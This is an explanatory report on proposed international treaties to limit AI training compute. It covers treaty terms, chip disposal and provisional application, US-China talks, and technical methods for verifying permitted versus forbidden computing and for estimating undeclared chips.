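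Finke recommends the five-year term, using as a model the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to do research before they committed to any cuts. Because AI moves faster than ozone loss, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. A new organization would spend the five years working out those conditions, which must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

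Under an unlimited term, a state that wants to keep the limits can do so by refusing to end them. Under a fixed term, on the most natural reading of Finke's proposal, a state that wants to resume racing can let the limits lapse by refusing both the conditions and the extension. A five-year term is also more than three times as long as cooperation stayed worthwhile in Gan's baseline model, where the breakout window shrinks as chips accumulate.

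Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on construction times. Finke's concern is that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when the outsider started building could respond in time. Four months is shorter than 72% of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. If no outsider could compete, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

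A ceiling that rises in steps needs a trigger for each step, and these are hard to write. In a safety test Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement that had accepted the first result would have raised the ceiling too early. Counting AI incidents is simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Finke rates progress in safety and preparedness as the most accurate trigger.

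Raising the ceiling is also hard to reverse. If a developer trains a stronger model under the higher ceiling, lowering the ceiling again does not remove the model. Scher and colleagues point out that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive checks. These are reasons to raise the ceiling in small steps with time between them.

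### Switching off, sealing and destroying chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let most chips keep running permitted work. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch those chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. The draft also sets rules for certified destruction. It has no plan for storing chips under seal, although nuclear inspectors use more than 23,000 seals to detect whether anyone has moved material or equipment.

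The three methods can be compared using an invented example in which Arden has taken 400,000 H100s out of use. Its crews can install 8,000 chips a day, and factories can deliver 50,000 new ones a month. Arden then breaks the treaty and starts a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. Its chips work at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic and join the run as they become available.

| Method | All 400,000 chips back in use | Banned run finished |
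| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched off but left in place | About a day | 6 days |
| Stored under seal | 50 days | 24 days |
| Destroyed, while factories keep delivering | 8 months | 53 days |
| Destroyed, along with the supply chain | A decade or more | A decade or more |

The last row uses an estimate by Scher and colleagues. The others follow from the assumed rates, and slower crews would lengthen the time in the second row. In this example, destroying chips worth $12.5 billion delays a violator only a month longer than storing them, because the factories replace them quickly. If the other side needed two months to restart its own program, as in an example from the last section, only the loss of the supply chain would leave it enough time. Controlling new chips therefore matters more than destroying old ones. Scher and colleagues let their council cap annual chip production for this reason,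 but *If Anyone Builds It* has no such clause.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a fourth method as part of their "Pause Button". Each chip would receive a license for a fixed number of operations and would stop or slow down when it had used them up, until an outside authority renewed the license. In principle, only the authority could restart the chips, and it could do so almost at once. If nobody acted, the chips would stop, so a pause would not depend on a government's willingness to order a shutdown. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a version using updates to the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but a well-funded state might forge licenses or disable the counter. A tamper-resistant version in hardware would take several years of research.

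### Starting before the treaty is in force

Both treaty drafts count their 120 days from entry into force. Neither has an article on ratification, the formal approval that often requires a legislature's vote. Companies can keep training models and buying chips while governments wait for those votes.

Treaty law lets states start earlier. Under Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains that the states have to agree to this, either in the treaty itself or in some other way, such as a separate treaty, a conference resolution or a declaration by one state that the others accept. They also choose the starting date and which articles to apply. The Arms Trade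 Treaty, for example, allows a state to apply just two of its articles early. Arden and Brenn could begin the chip register and the training ceiling on the day they signed, and wait for their parliaments to approve the articles on surrendering chips and using force.

Unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application is legally binding. A state that breaks its obligations is responsible under international law, and it cannot use its own laws as an excuse unless its consent clearly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. Many agreements add a wider exception by applying only as far as domestic law allows. In a compute agreement, this exception would be a serious loophole. If a court in Arden ruled that the government had no power to make companies register their chips, Arden could drop the register while Brenn was still bound by it.

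By default, a state can end its provisional obligations by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission sets no waiting period, though states can agree on one. An energy agreement among West African states sets a 60-day period, while a 2004 agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands lets either side stop at any time. Under the default rule, Arden could observe the training ceiling for ten months and then leave by letter, without giving the 12 months' notice or surrendering the chips that the exit article requires. Negotiators can prevent this by making the exit article apply provisionally too.

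Draft agreements can also set a final date for provisional application, so that it does not continue for decades, as it did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A 1994 agreement on seabed mining was to stop applying provisionally in November 1998 if too few states had consented to be bound by then.

### The critics' questions

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* includes five questions that Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, put to supporters of a pause. The hardest is about how a US–China agreement would end. Ball asks what measurable goal the two countries would have to reach, who would decide that they had reached it, and what would happen if only one of them thought so.

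Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, both governments decide when to lift the limits, and the limits stay if they disagree. Under Finke's proposal the parties also decide, but the limits probably lapse if they disagree. Nobody has supplied a measurable goal for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: a years-long record of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expert consensus on the methods, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. They leave the details open and put none of these conditions in the treaty's articles. Finke expects that several years under the limits would help the new organization write better conditions. That may be true, but it postpones the negotiation to a time when one side may be much stronger, which is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

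Ball also asks whether governments would have to stop investors from funding AI abroad and take away researchers' passports, and whether such measures belong in a democracy. Neither draft includes general capital controls or travel bans. Both forbid governments from funding banned research or helping others do it. They also set a presumption against selling chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty, so investors could buy little with money sent there. Inspectors could interview researchers and monitor their employment. *If Anyone Builds It* would also have them monitor researchers' whereabouts, which the version by Scher and colleagues does not include.

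Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and that an unrestricted race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. The comparison gives a reason to accept some surveillance, but they rely on narrow powers, openness and control by several countries to make it safe.

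Ball's last question is whether the agreement would have to be global, and the drafters agree that it would. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

Other critics doubt that governments would sign at all. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI, and that checking compliance would expose secrets that both powers guard. Governments also change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can finish a treaty. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as a technical law on a minor subject and almost failed when AI became politically important. Leicht expects governments to make narrow agreements in a hurry after a crisis, and advises researchers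 to prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt then.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but they want a text ready for when it does. The two sides therefore agree about preparation but disagree about waiting. Every year of delay adds chips that inspectors would have to find, and a crisis may come only after someone has trained a dangerous model, when limits on training would no longer be enough.

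Another objection is that emergency controls might never be lifted. A treaty with no end date creates an agency, inspectors and new state powers, and the people who hold these powers have reasons to find that the danger continues. Scher and colleagues reply with a review conference every three years. They also argue that lifting limits too early is the worse mistake, because it may lead to an irreversible disaster, while keeping them too long delays benefits. But the conference cannot end the treaty if a single council member refuses, perhaps because it benefits from the limits, so the reviews offer little protection against permanent controls.

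Finke's end date offers much more, though it may come too early. Drafters could reduce that risk by having different parts of a treaty last for different periods. For example, the powers to monitor researchers could expire after five years unless legislatures renewed them, while the limits on chips continued.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have not announced any limits on compute. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which scheduled the next exchange for November. The American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

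The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency system in September, but that the two countries still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use the November meetings to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

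Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. The United States had tightened its chip controls that same week. Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, which one analyst thought would make it harder for him to keep his promises.

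Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty in six stages. The first includes a joint declaration by the two leaders. The second includes secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on a training ban and on gathering chips begin only in the third. Trump and Xi were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

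## Tests of whether permitted computing can be told from forbidden computing

If a ban on new training runs lets existing models keep working, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors must be able to tell training from inference inside a busy data center. In small experiments, ordinary training has been easy to recognize. Checking an operator that wants to deceive the inspectors is harder, because the operator owns the chips, runs the software and controls the building. Researchers have proposed several checks for this situation and built small prototypes of some, but no prototype has been tested against a determined cheat in a full-size data center.

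### Limiting the links between servers

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it on different servers. Each server processes different data, works out how the model should change, and sends those changes, called gradients, to the others at each of thousands of steps. Servers that run a finished model, which is called inference, exchange little data, because each one receives a question and returns an answer, and text takes up very little space. A cap on traffic between servers should therefore make training extremely slow but barely affect inference.

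*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data servers would have to move to train DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to answer questions with it. One set of gradients for a model that size fills about 1.34 terabytes (TB). If a training step takes ten seconds, each server has to send and receive a total of about 260 gigabytes (GB) a second. When answering questions, 72 chips running the same model produce at most about 720,000 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word and takes about two bytes to store, so this output is at most about 1.4 megabytes (MB) a second, nearly 200,000 times less than each server's training traffic.

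They then measured the difference on real hardware, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and recorded the traffic between them every 15 seconds.

| Work on the two servers | Traffic between them |
| --- | --- |
| Training two language models in the ordinary way | 2 to 3 GB a second, without a break |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes (KB) a second |
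| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 KB a second |
| Generating five-second videos | Under 1 MB a second, with long gaps |
| Training with a method that rarely communicates | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, with silence between them |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest capping traffic between servers at 1 MB a second. One ordinary training run sent more than 10 TB between the servers, which takes about 80 minutes at 2 GB a second but would take 116 days under the cap.

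The training method in the last row synchronizes the servers only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic to about 100 GB, but the remaining bursts were still far larger than any from inference, and they set off the alarm. A hard cap, however, delays such a run much less than it delays an ordinary one. Link limits are therefore less effective against training methods that need little communication, and researchers are still improving those methods.

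The experiment used only four chips and small models, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Loading a permitted model onto a server exceeded the cap, so a working scheme would need a supervised exception for loading.

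### How tight a cap can be

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer used Google's traffic to estimate how low a cap could go without harming customers. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month, and in late 2025 it had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or 30,000 racks at about 100 per rack. Each rack therefore handles an average of 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,200 a second, which is roughly 20 KB of text. A cap of 100 KB a second per rack would allow five times that average load, leaving normal service intact.

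Under the same cap, sending a 3 GB file, roughly the size of a small AI model, would take about 8.3 hours. The next table compares this with looser limits. Its last column shows how long it would take to send one set of gradients for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, a transfer that ordinary training makes at every step.

| Link | Speed | 3 GB file | One set of gradients (1.34 TB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
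| High-speed cable between racks | 400 GB a second | Under 0.01 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Lucid Computing's proposed cap | 125 MB a second | 24 seconds | 3 hours |
| Cap from the A100 experiment | 1 MB a second | 50 minutes | 16 days |
| Clymer's cap | 100 KB a second | 8 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |

The cap in the second row comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* by Lucid Computing, a company that plans to build such a system. Lucid Computing designed for peaks, whereas Clymer's calculation uses an average. The company estimates that a fully loaded rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips could take in 450,000 tokens a second, more than 70 times the average for a Google rack. Including the packaging that internet traffic needs, text would require 5 to 6 MB a second, and work with many images 30 to 60 MB. Lucid Computing therefore proposes a cap 1,250 times looser than Clymer's.

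Lucid Computing estimates that its cap would still make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least 350 times slower, or require 350 times as many chips. An AI system produced these estimates, and the company has not yet built the design. The cap would be less effective against training models smaller than today's largest. The design would also change how companies serve their customers, because the monitored racks could only run inference. A computer outside the rack would have to handle any web searches or programs a model needs to run.

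Clymer doubts that link limits alone would slow training much, mainly because reinforcement learning needs so little communication. But any one of three stronger measures would probably make training with current methods impractical:

- recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could carry undeclared data
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes
- proving that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computing.

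### Recording a cluster's external traffic

Recomputation needs a trustworthy record of what the servers received and produced. The operator has to commit to that record before learning which parts inspectors will check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. The device sits on every link between the data center and the outside world. It replaces the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary identification numbers, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule.
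2. It computes a hash of each packet's contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the contents change, and nobody can calculate the contents from it. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the full data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check the hash and re-run the work.

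The main advantage of the design is that it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Neither government could be sure that a chip made by the other, or by a supplier the other might have infiltrated, had no hidden functions. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

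Cankaya and colleagues instead use an optical splitter, made by fusing two glass fibers, which copies a light signal without processing it. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope. The operator uses one copy of the signal to check that the verifier receives only correct hashes. Where the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

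The operator would have to store a lot of data, but the cost is small. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second for a year. If every token travels in its own packet, the least efficient case, the operator stores 1,260 million GB and the verifier stores 200 million GB of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Sending several tokens per packet would greatly reduce the storage needed. It would also protect customers' privacy, because if a packet held only one token, a verifier could identify it from its hash by trying all 200,000 or so possibilities.

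The verifier needs to check only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand, regardless of the data center's size.

The weak point is recomputation. Two chips running the same model on the same question can give slightly different results, so inspectors have had to accept small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves unverified about 0.1 of the roughly 17 bits that a token can carry. That is roughly half a percent, some 50 times the leakage Clymer would allow. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, it adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. The design also fails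 if data can leave by another route, such as radio, so the building would need guards and sensors.

Nobody has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a fast link in an AI data center carries 400 gigabits (400,000 megabits) a second or more. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a prototype of the recording part, in which one server with a 32-core processor kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets had the usual 1,500 bytes or more. It fell behind with the smallest packets, which can arrive at 595 million a second.

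The hashing methods that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key, which suits a recorder that only the verifier controls. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator also has to recompute every hash, so a method without a secret key would fit better. The only such method that Amodo Design tested on live traffic, BLAKE3, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. A reconfigurable chip may solve this. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve hashing circuits could handle 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of a $4,000 chip.

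### Re-running a sample of the work

The small mismatches come from rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds up to 1.01. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Engineers have often treated the resulting differences as random noise.

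Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that they are almost entirely predictable. Cankaya ran unmodified versions of two popular inference programs on rented Nvidia chips, typically with texts of 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched to the last bit if five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the software versions
- the format in which the model's numbers were stored
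- the way the work was split between chips
- the batch size, which is the number of requests that a chip handles together.

Two A100 cards in two companies' data centers gave identical results, except on a group of models with heavily compressed numbers. For these models, one piece of software added the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finished, and repeated runs differed. Running the same model with other software made the results repeatable.

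Normally only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log just one extra whole number per pass through the model. An earlier method of getting matching results made the output independent of batch size, but it slowed the chips by about 20%.

Inspectors would not need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how Nvidia chips round numbers, and used it to predict the exact results of the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. In one test it reproduced a complete pass through a 36-layer language model. The program is slow because Cankaya has not optimized it, and nobody has settled how much delay inspectors could accept.

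If results match exactly, each check either passes or fails, and the leakage depends on how many records inspectors sample. By the formula above, 32,000 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.01% of its records. If a record holds 1,000 tokens, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the storage example produces 200,000 records a second. Inspectors would draw their sample at random from the whole period under review, but the amount they re-ran would equal less than a fifth of a second of the cluster's output.

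That makes Clymer's 0.01% look reachable, but Cankaya tested individual chips and small groups of them. A working data center changes its software often, and a stray memory error can produce the same mismatch as a false record. Avenhaus showed that false alarms raise the detection chance an agreement needs. The parties would have to measure the rate of honest mistakes before the agreement starts and decide how to investigate a mismatch.

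Recomputation also requires the model and customers' data, which the operator will not want to hand to a rival government. Cankaya's system overview proposes a sealed room inside the operator's data center with three independent computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each re-runs the sampled work, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree. The room needs much stricter protection than the data center around it, because its computers hold a company's most valuable secrets and even a few leaked bits could matter.

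A mathematical proof could replace the sealed room. The operator would send a proof that a particular model produced a particular output, and the verifier could check it without seeing the model. Generating such proofs still takes a lot of computation. Cankaya's overview cites a system that needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) describes a newer proof for results that match to the last bit. Its verifier rejects a proof made with the wrong model before starting any computationally heavy checking.

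### Wiping the memory

Under a tight link cap, an operator could load a large undeclared file onto its servers only slowly, and would have to start again if inspectors wiped the memory before the file was complete. At 100 KB a second, the 3 GB file would take more than eight hours to load, so if inspectors wiped the memory every few minutes, only a tiny part of the file could arrive between wipes. This is why Clymer pairs frequent wipes with a tight cap.

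The verifier must be able to confirm a wipe on machines it does not trust. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the verifier sends a short random number, which the server uses to calculate filler data for every memory location. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. Recalculating the filler takes longer than that, so correct answers mean the server stored it and had no room for anything else. All the machines in a group must do this at the same time. Afterward, the operator reloads the approved model through a channel that inspectors supervise.

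Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The company cleared more than 1,900 of the 2,000 MB of memory, along with an attached disk. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could calculate the filler, and from that estimated that wiping the memory of one tray of a newer Nvidia rack would take about 43 minutes.

Disks take much longer to fill. One advertised at 4,000 MB a second slowed to an average of about 160 MB a second once its fast section was full, and writing 1 TB took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a tray with 15 TB of disks would need about 24 hours.

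A wipe takes 43 minutes, so it cannot be repeated every few minutes. Inspectors could instead order one every eight hours, just before the 3 GB file would finish arriving under Clymer's cap. The servers would then be out of service about 9% of the time. This schedule works only if the servers have no disks of their own, and Amodo Design is considering data centers that keep disks separate. It also depends on Clymer's tight cap, because under Lucid Computing's looser limit the file would arrive in 24 seconds, too fast for any practical schedule of wipes.

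A wipe can't cover all of a computer's memory, because the wiping program needs a small part of it to run. Clymer thinks a wipe has to cover more than 99.99%. In a rack with 100 chips of 192 GB each, 1 GB is already 0.005% of the total. Amodo Design expects to leave less than about 1 GB unwiped, but if every tray in a rack left that much, the rack could miss the target.

The timing test is also unfinished. Amodo Design has not yet reported how long the questioning takes. According to Cankaya's overview, nobody has shown that a verifier can use response times over a network to tell whether an answer came from one server's memory or its neighbor's.

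### Accounting for the whole machine

An operator could pass every recomputation check and still have chips left for other work. Proof of work and proof of memory address this. Inspectors first recompute a sample to confirm that the declared work ran, then measure the chip-hours or memory it requires and compare that with what the servers can provide. If the declared work needs 96,000 chip-hours and the servers can supply 100,000, inspectors cannot account for 4% of the capacity.

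Clymer puts the target at 95% because a country might keep around 5% of its chips in undeclared data centers. A gap smaller than 5% at the declared sites would add little to what the country could already do with those chips.

When Clymer wrote, nobody had demonstrated a robust version. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timed puzzles and memory tests for when the verifier trusts neither the computer nor the chip. The tests are meant to give a useful signal of how busy a chip is, which is easier than fully accounting for the chip's work.

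The clearest numbers come from a related idea, measuring electricity. Every calculation uses energy, and inspectors can put a meter on the cable outside the machine, where the operator's software cannot change the reading. Such a meter could still miss undeclared work because the energy an operation uses varies with the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much it could miss.

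An invented example, which leaves out the energy for cooling and idling, shows how uncertainty about the energy used per operation can hide undeclared work. A machine can do 100 operations, and its operator declares 50. Each declared operation could use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, so the declared work could use between 50 and 70 units. If the meter reads 70, inspectors cannot rule out that 20 of those units went to something else. If an operation can use as little as 0.5 units, that is enough for 40 undeclared operations, or 40% of the machine's capacity. If the inspectors re-run the declared work on the same type of chip at the same settings and find that it uses between 1.18 and 1.22 units per operation, the expected total narrows to between 59 and 61 units. A reading of 61 could then hide at most 2 units, enough for 4 undeclared operations.

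Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on A100 chips. Inspectors with only the meter reading could miss undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity, a cautious upper limit that assumes every uncertainty favors the cheat at once. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to define its capacity. In a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work, at least 41% went undetected.

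When inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose the strictest other rules, the upper limit fell to 5.9%, so about 94% of the machine was accounted for, just short of Clymer's target. The result also assumes a perfect meter and separate proof that the declared work ran, so a power meter could add to recomputation but not replace it.

### How long it would take to install the checks

Clymer judged which checks governments could install securely with a year's notice:

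| Measure | Ready within a year? |
| --- | --- |
| Removing the high-speed cables between racks | Yes |
| Capping traffic at 100 KB a second | Yes |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Probably, but it was unclear whether leakage could fall below 1% |
| Wiping memory | Perhaps not, because the wipe has to be almost complete |
| Proof of work or memory | Probably, but with many practical problems |

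Clymer later became more optimistic and now thinks recomputation and proof of memory are probably workable at short notice. Cankaya's June 2026 result on exact matching supports this view of recomputation.

Cankaya's overview sets a goal of deployment within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate their recording device in a few months. But Cankaya warns in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is not yet known whether factories can make enough secure recorders in time to equip every large data center.

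A year is much longer than the 120-day deadline in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. If the checks were not ready in time, operators would have to switch off chips that inspectors could not yet monitor, and the owners of permitted services would bear the cost. A year of installation would also use up more than half of the 18.9 months for which Gan's baseline pause stays worthwhile. Both are reasons to build the prototypes and try to defeat them before an agreement exists.

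Clymer thinks that if governments installed one of the stronger checks early enough, developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work under it. By then engineers might have two years of experience with verification and could start building security into the chips themselves. Clymer does not expect this estimate to hold if AI systems are already speeding up AI research, because those systems could also find such methods faster.

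Governments and companies could start now with the weakest version, software monitors for network traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that these monitors take a couple of person-weeks to install and reveal nothing about the content of the traffic. An operator could falsify the readings, so the monitors suit companies that want to show their own regulator what they are doing. They would also measure how much traffic normal inference produces in a real data center, which negotiators would need to know before agreeing on a cap.

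## Estimates of the chips that nobody has declared

An operator could pass every check in the previous section and still break an agreement with chips in a building that inspectors have never heard of. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted their measures into three tasks:

- Prevent escape: make sure that chips at monitored sites do no forbidden work.
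- Prevent uncontrolled acquisition: make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
- Detect hidden capacity: find the chips that already exist elsewhere.

The proposals focus on preventing escape, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first. Because algorithms keep improving, an agreement has to control ever smaller groups of chips. This makes little difference at a monitored site, where inspectors watch each chip and can cut the building's power as a last resort. Governments could also still trace new chips from the factory or, at worst, stop production, because only three companies make the high-speed memory the chips need and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. But a hidden site with 100 chips looks much more like an ordinary building than one with 100,000, and a search would have to cover far more buildings of that size.

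This ranking is based only on technical feasibility. The other two tasks could fail first if a government refuses to admit inspectors or companies fight chip tracking in court.

If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The size of that search would depend on how many chips are missing from existing records.

### Counting by sales and by site

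Epoch AI counts chips in two ways. For *AI Chip Sales*, it works from chip companies' revenue, prices and public statements, and from analysts' estimates. Its ranges typically extend to about 1.5 times above or below the central figure. By this method, companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (Koopmanschap and Barten call these 20.2 million chips, but one recent chip can count as several H100-equivalents.)

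Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), an error in how Epoch AI handled Oracle's chips made the "other" category about 1 million too high until April. The error was about as large as the total number of chips that inspectors might be looking for.

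The second method counts data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's cataloged sites held 15% of the world's chips in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The catalog covered 26% by the end of March 2026. By 3 December it covered 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

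A research group using commercial satellite images and public documents tripled its coverage in about a year, and intelligence agencies could presumably do better. But most of the group's catalog covers the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits, and American inspectors would need the same information about China.

Counting sites also misses chips that nobody has installed yet. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips enter service three months after they are sold. On that assumption, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power would have been in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centers, where a government could divert it most easily.

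### What satellite images and electricity records reveal

Epoch AI recognizes a data center by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful clue, but it becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How common it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
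| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare: 3% of small and mid-size US commercial buildings have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

The limit of about 10 MW rests largely on one test by Clymer, whose classifier found every data center above 10 MW in a sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four sites are too few to set the limit precisely, and more effort might reveal smaller data centers.

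Some data centers above the limit are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also expects to miss many sites below 100 MW, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable from 10 MW. Both can be right, because recognizing a data center in a photograph is easier than knowing which buildings to photograph. Epoch AI usually learns where to look from news reports and company announcements, and a secret site would produce neither.

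The limit applies to power rather than computing, so it becomes less useful as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Chinese site with 170 MW for its computers holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. A 10 MW site with the same efficiency would hold about 4,800. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data center by computing capacity, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. A 10 MW site with that efficiency would hold about 11,800.

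Electricity records can also help identify undeclared data centers, which draw nearly constant power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills do the same. The United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 MW. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, and a government could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. The records are still useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use a suspicious amount of power. Vibration sensors can help confirm an underground site by detecting its cooling equipment, but someone has to suspect the site first and place the sensors nearby.

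Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government actively hiding its chips could have secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a larger site would be difficult to conceal.

### Chips smuggled into China

A large undeclared stock probably exists already. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. That is about a third of China's total and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

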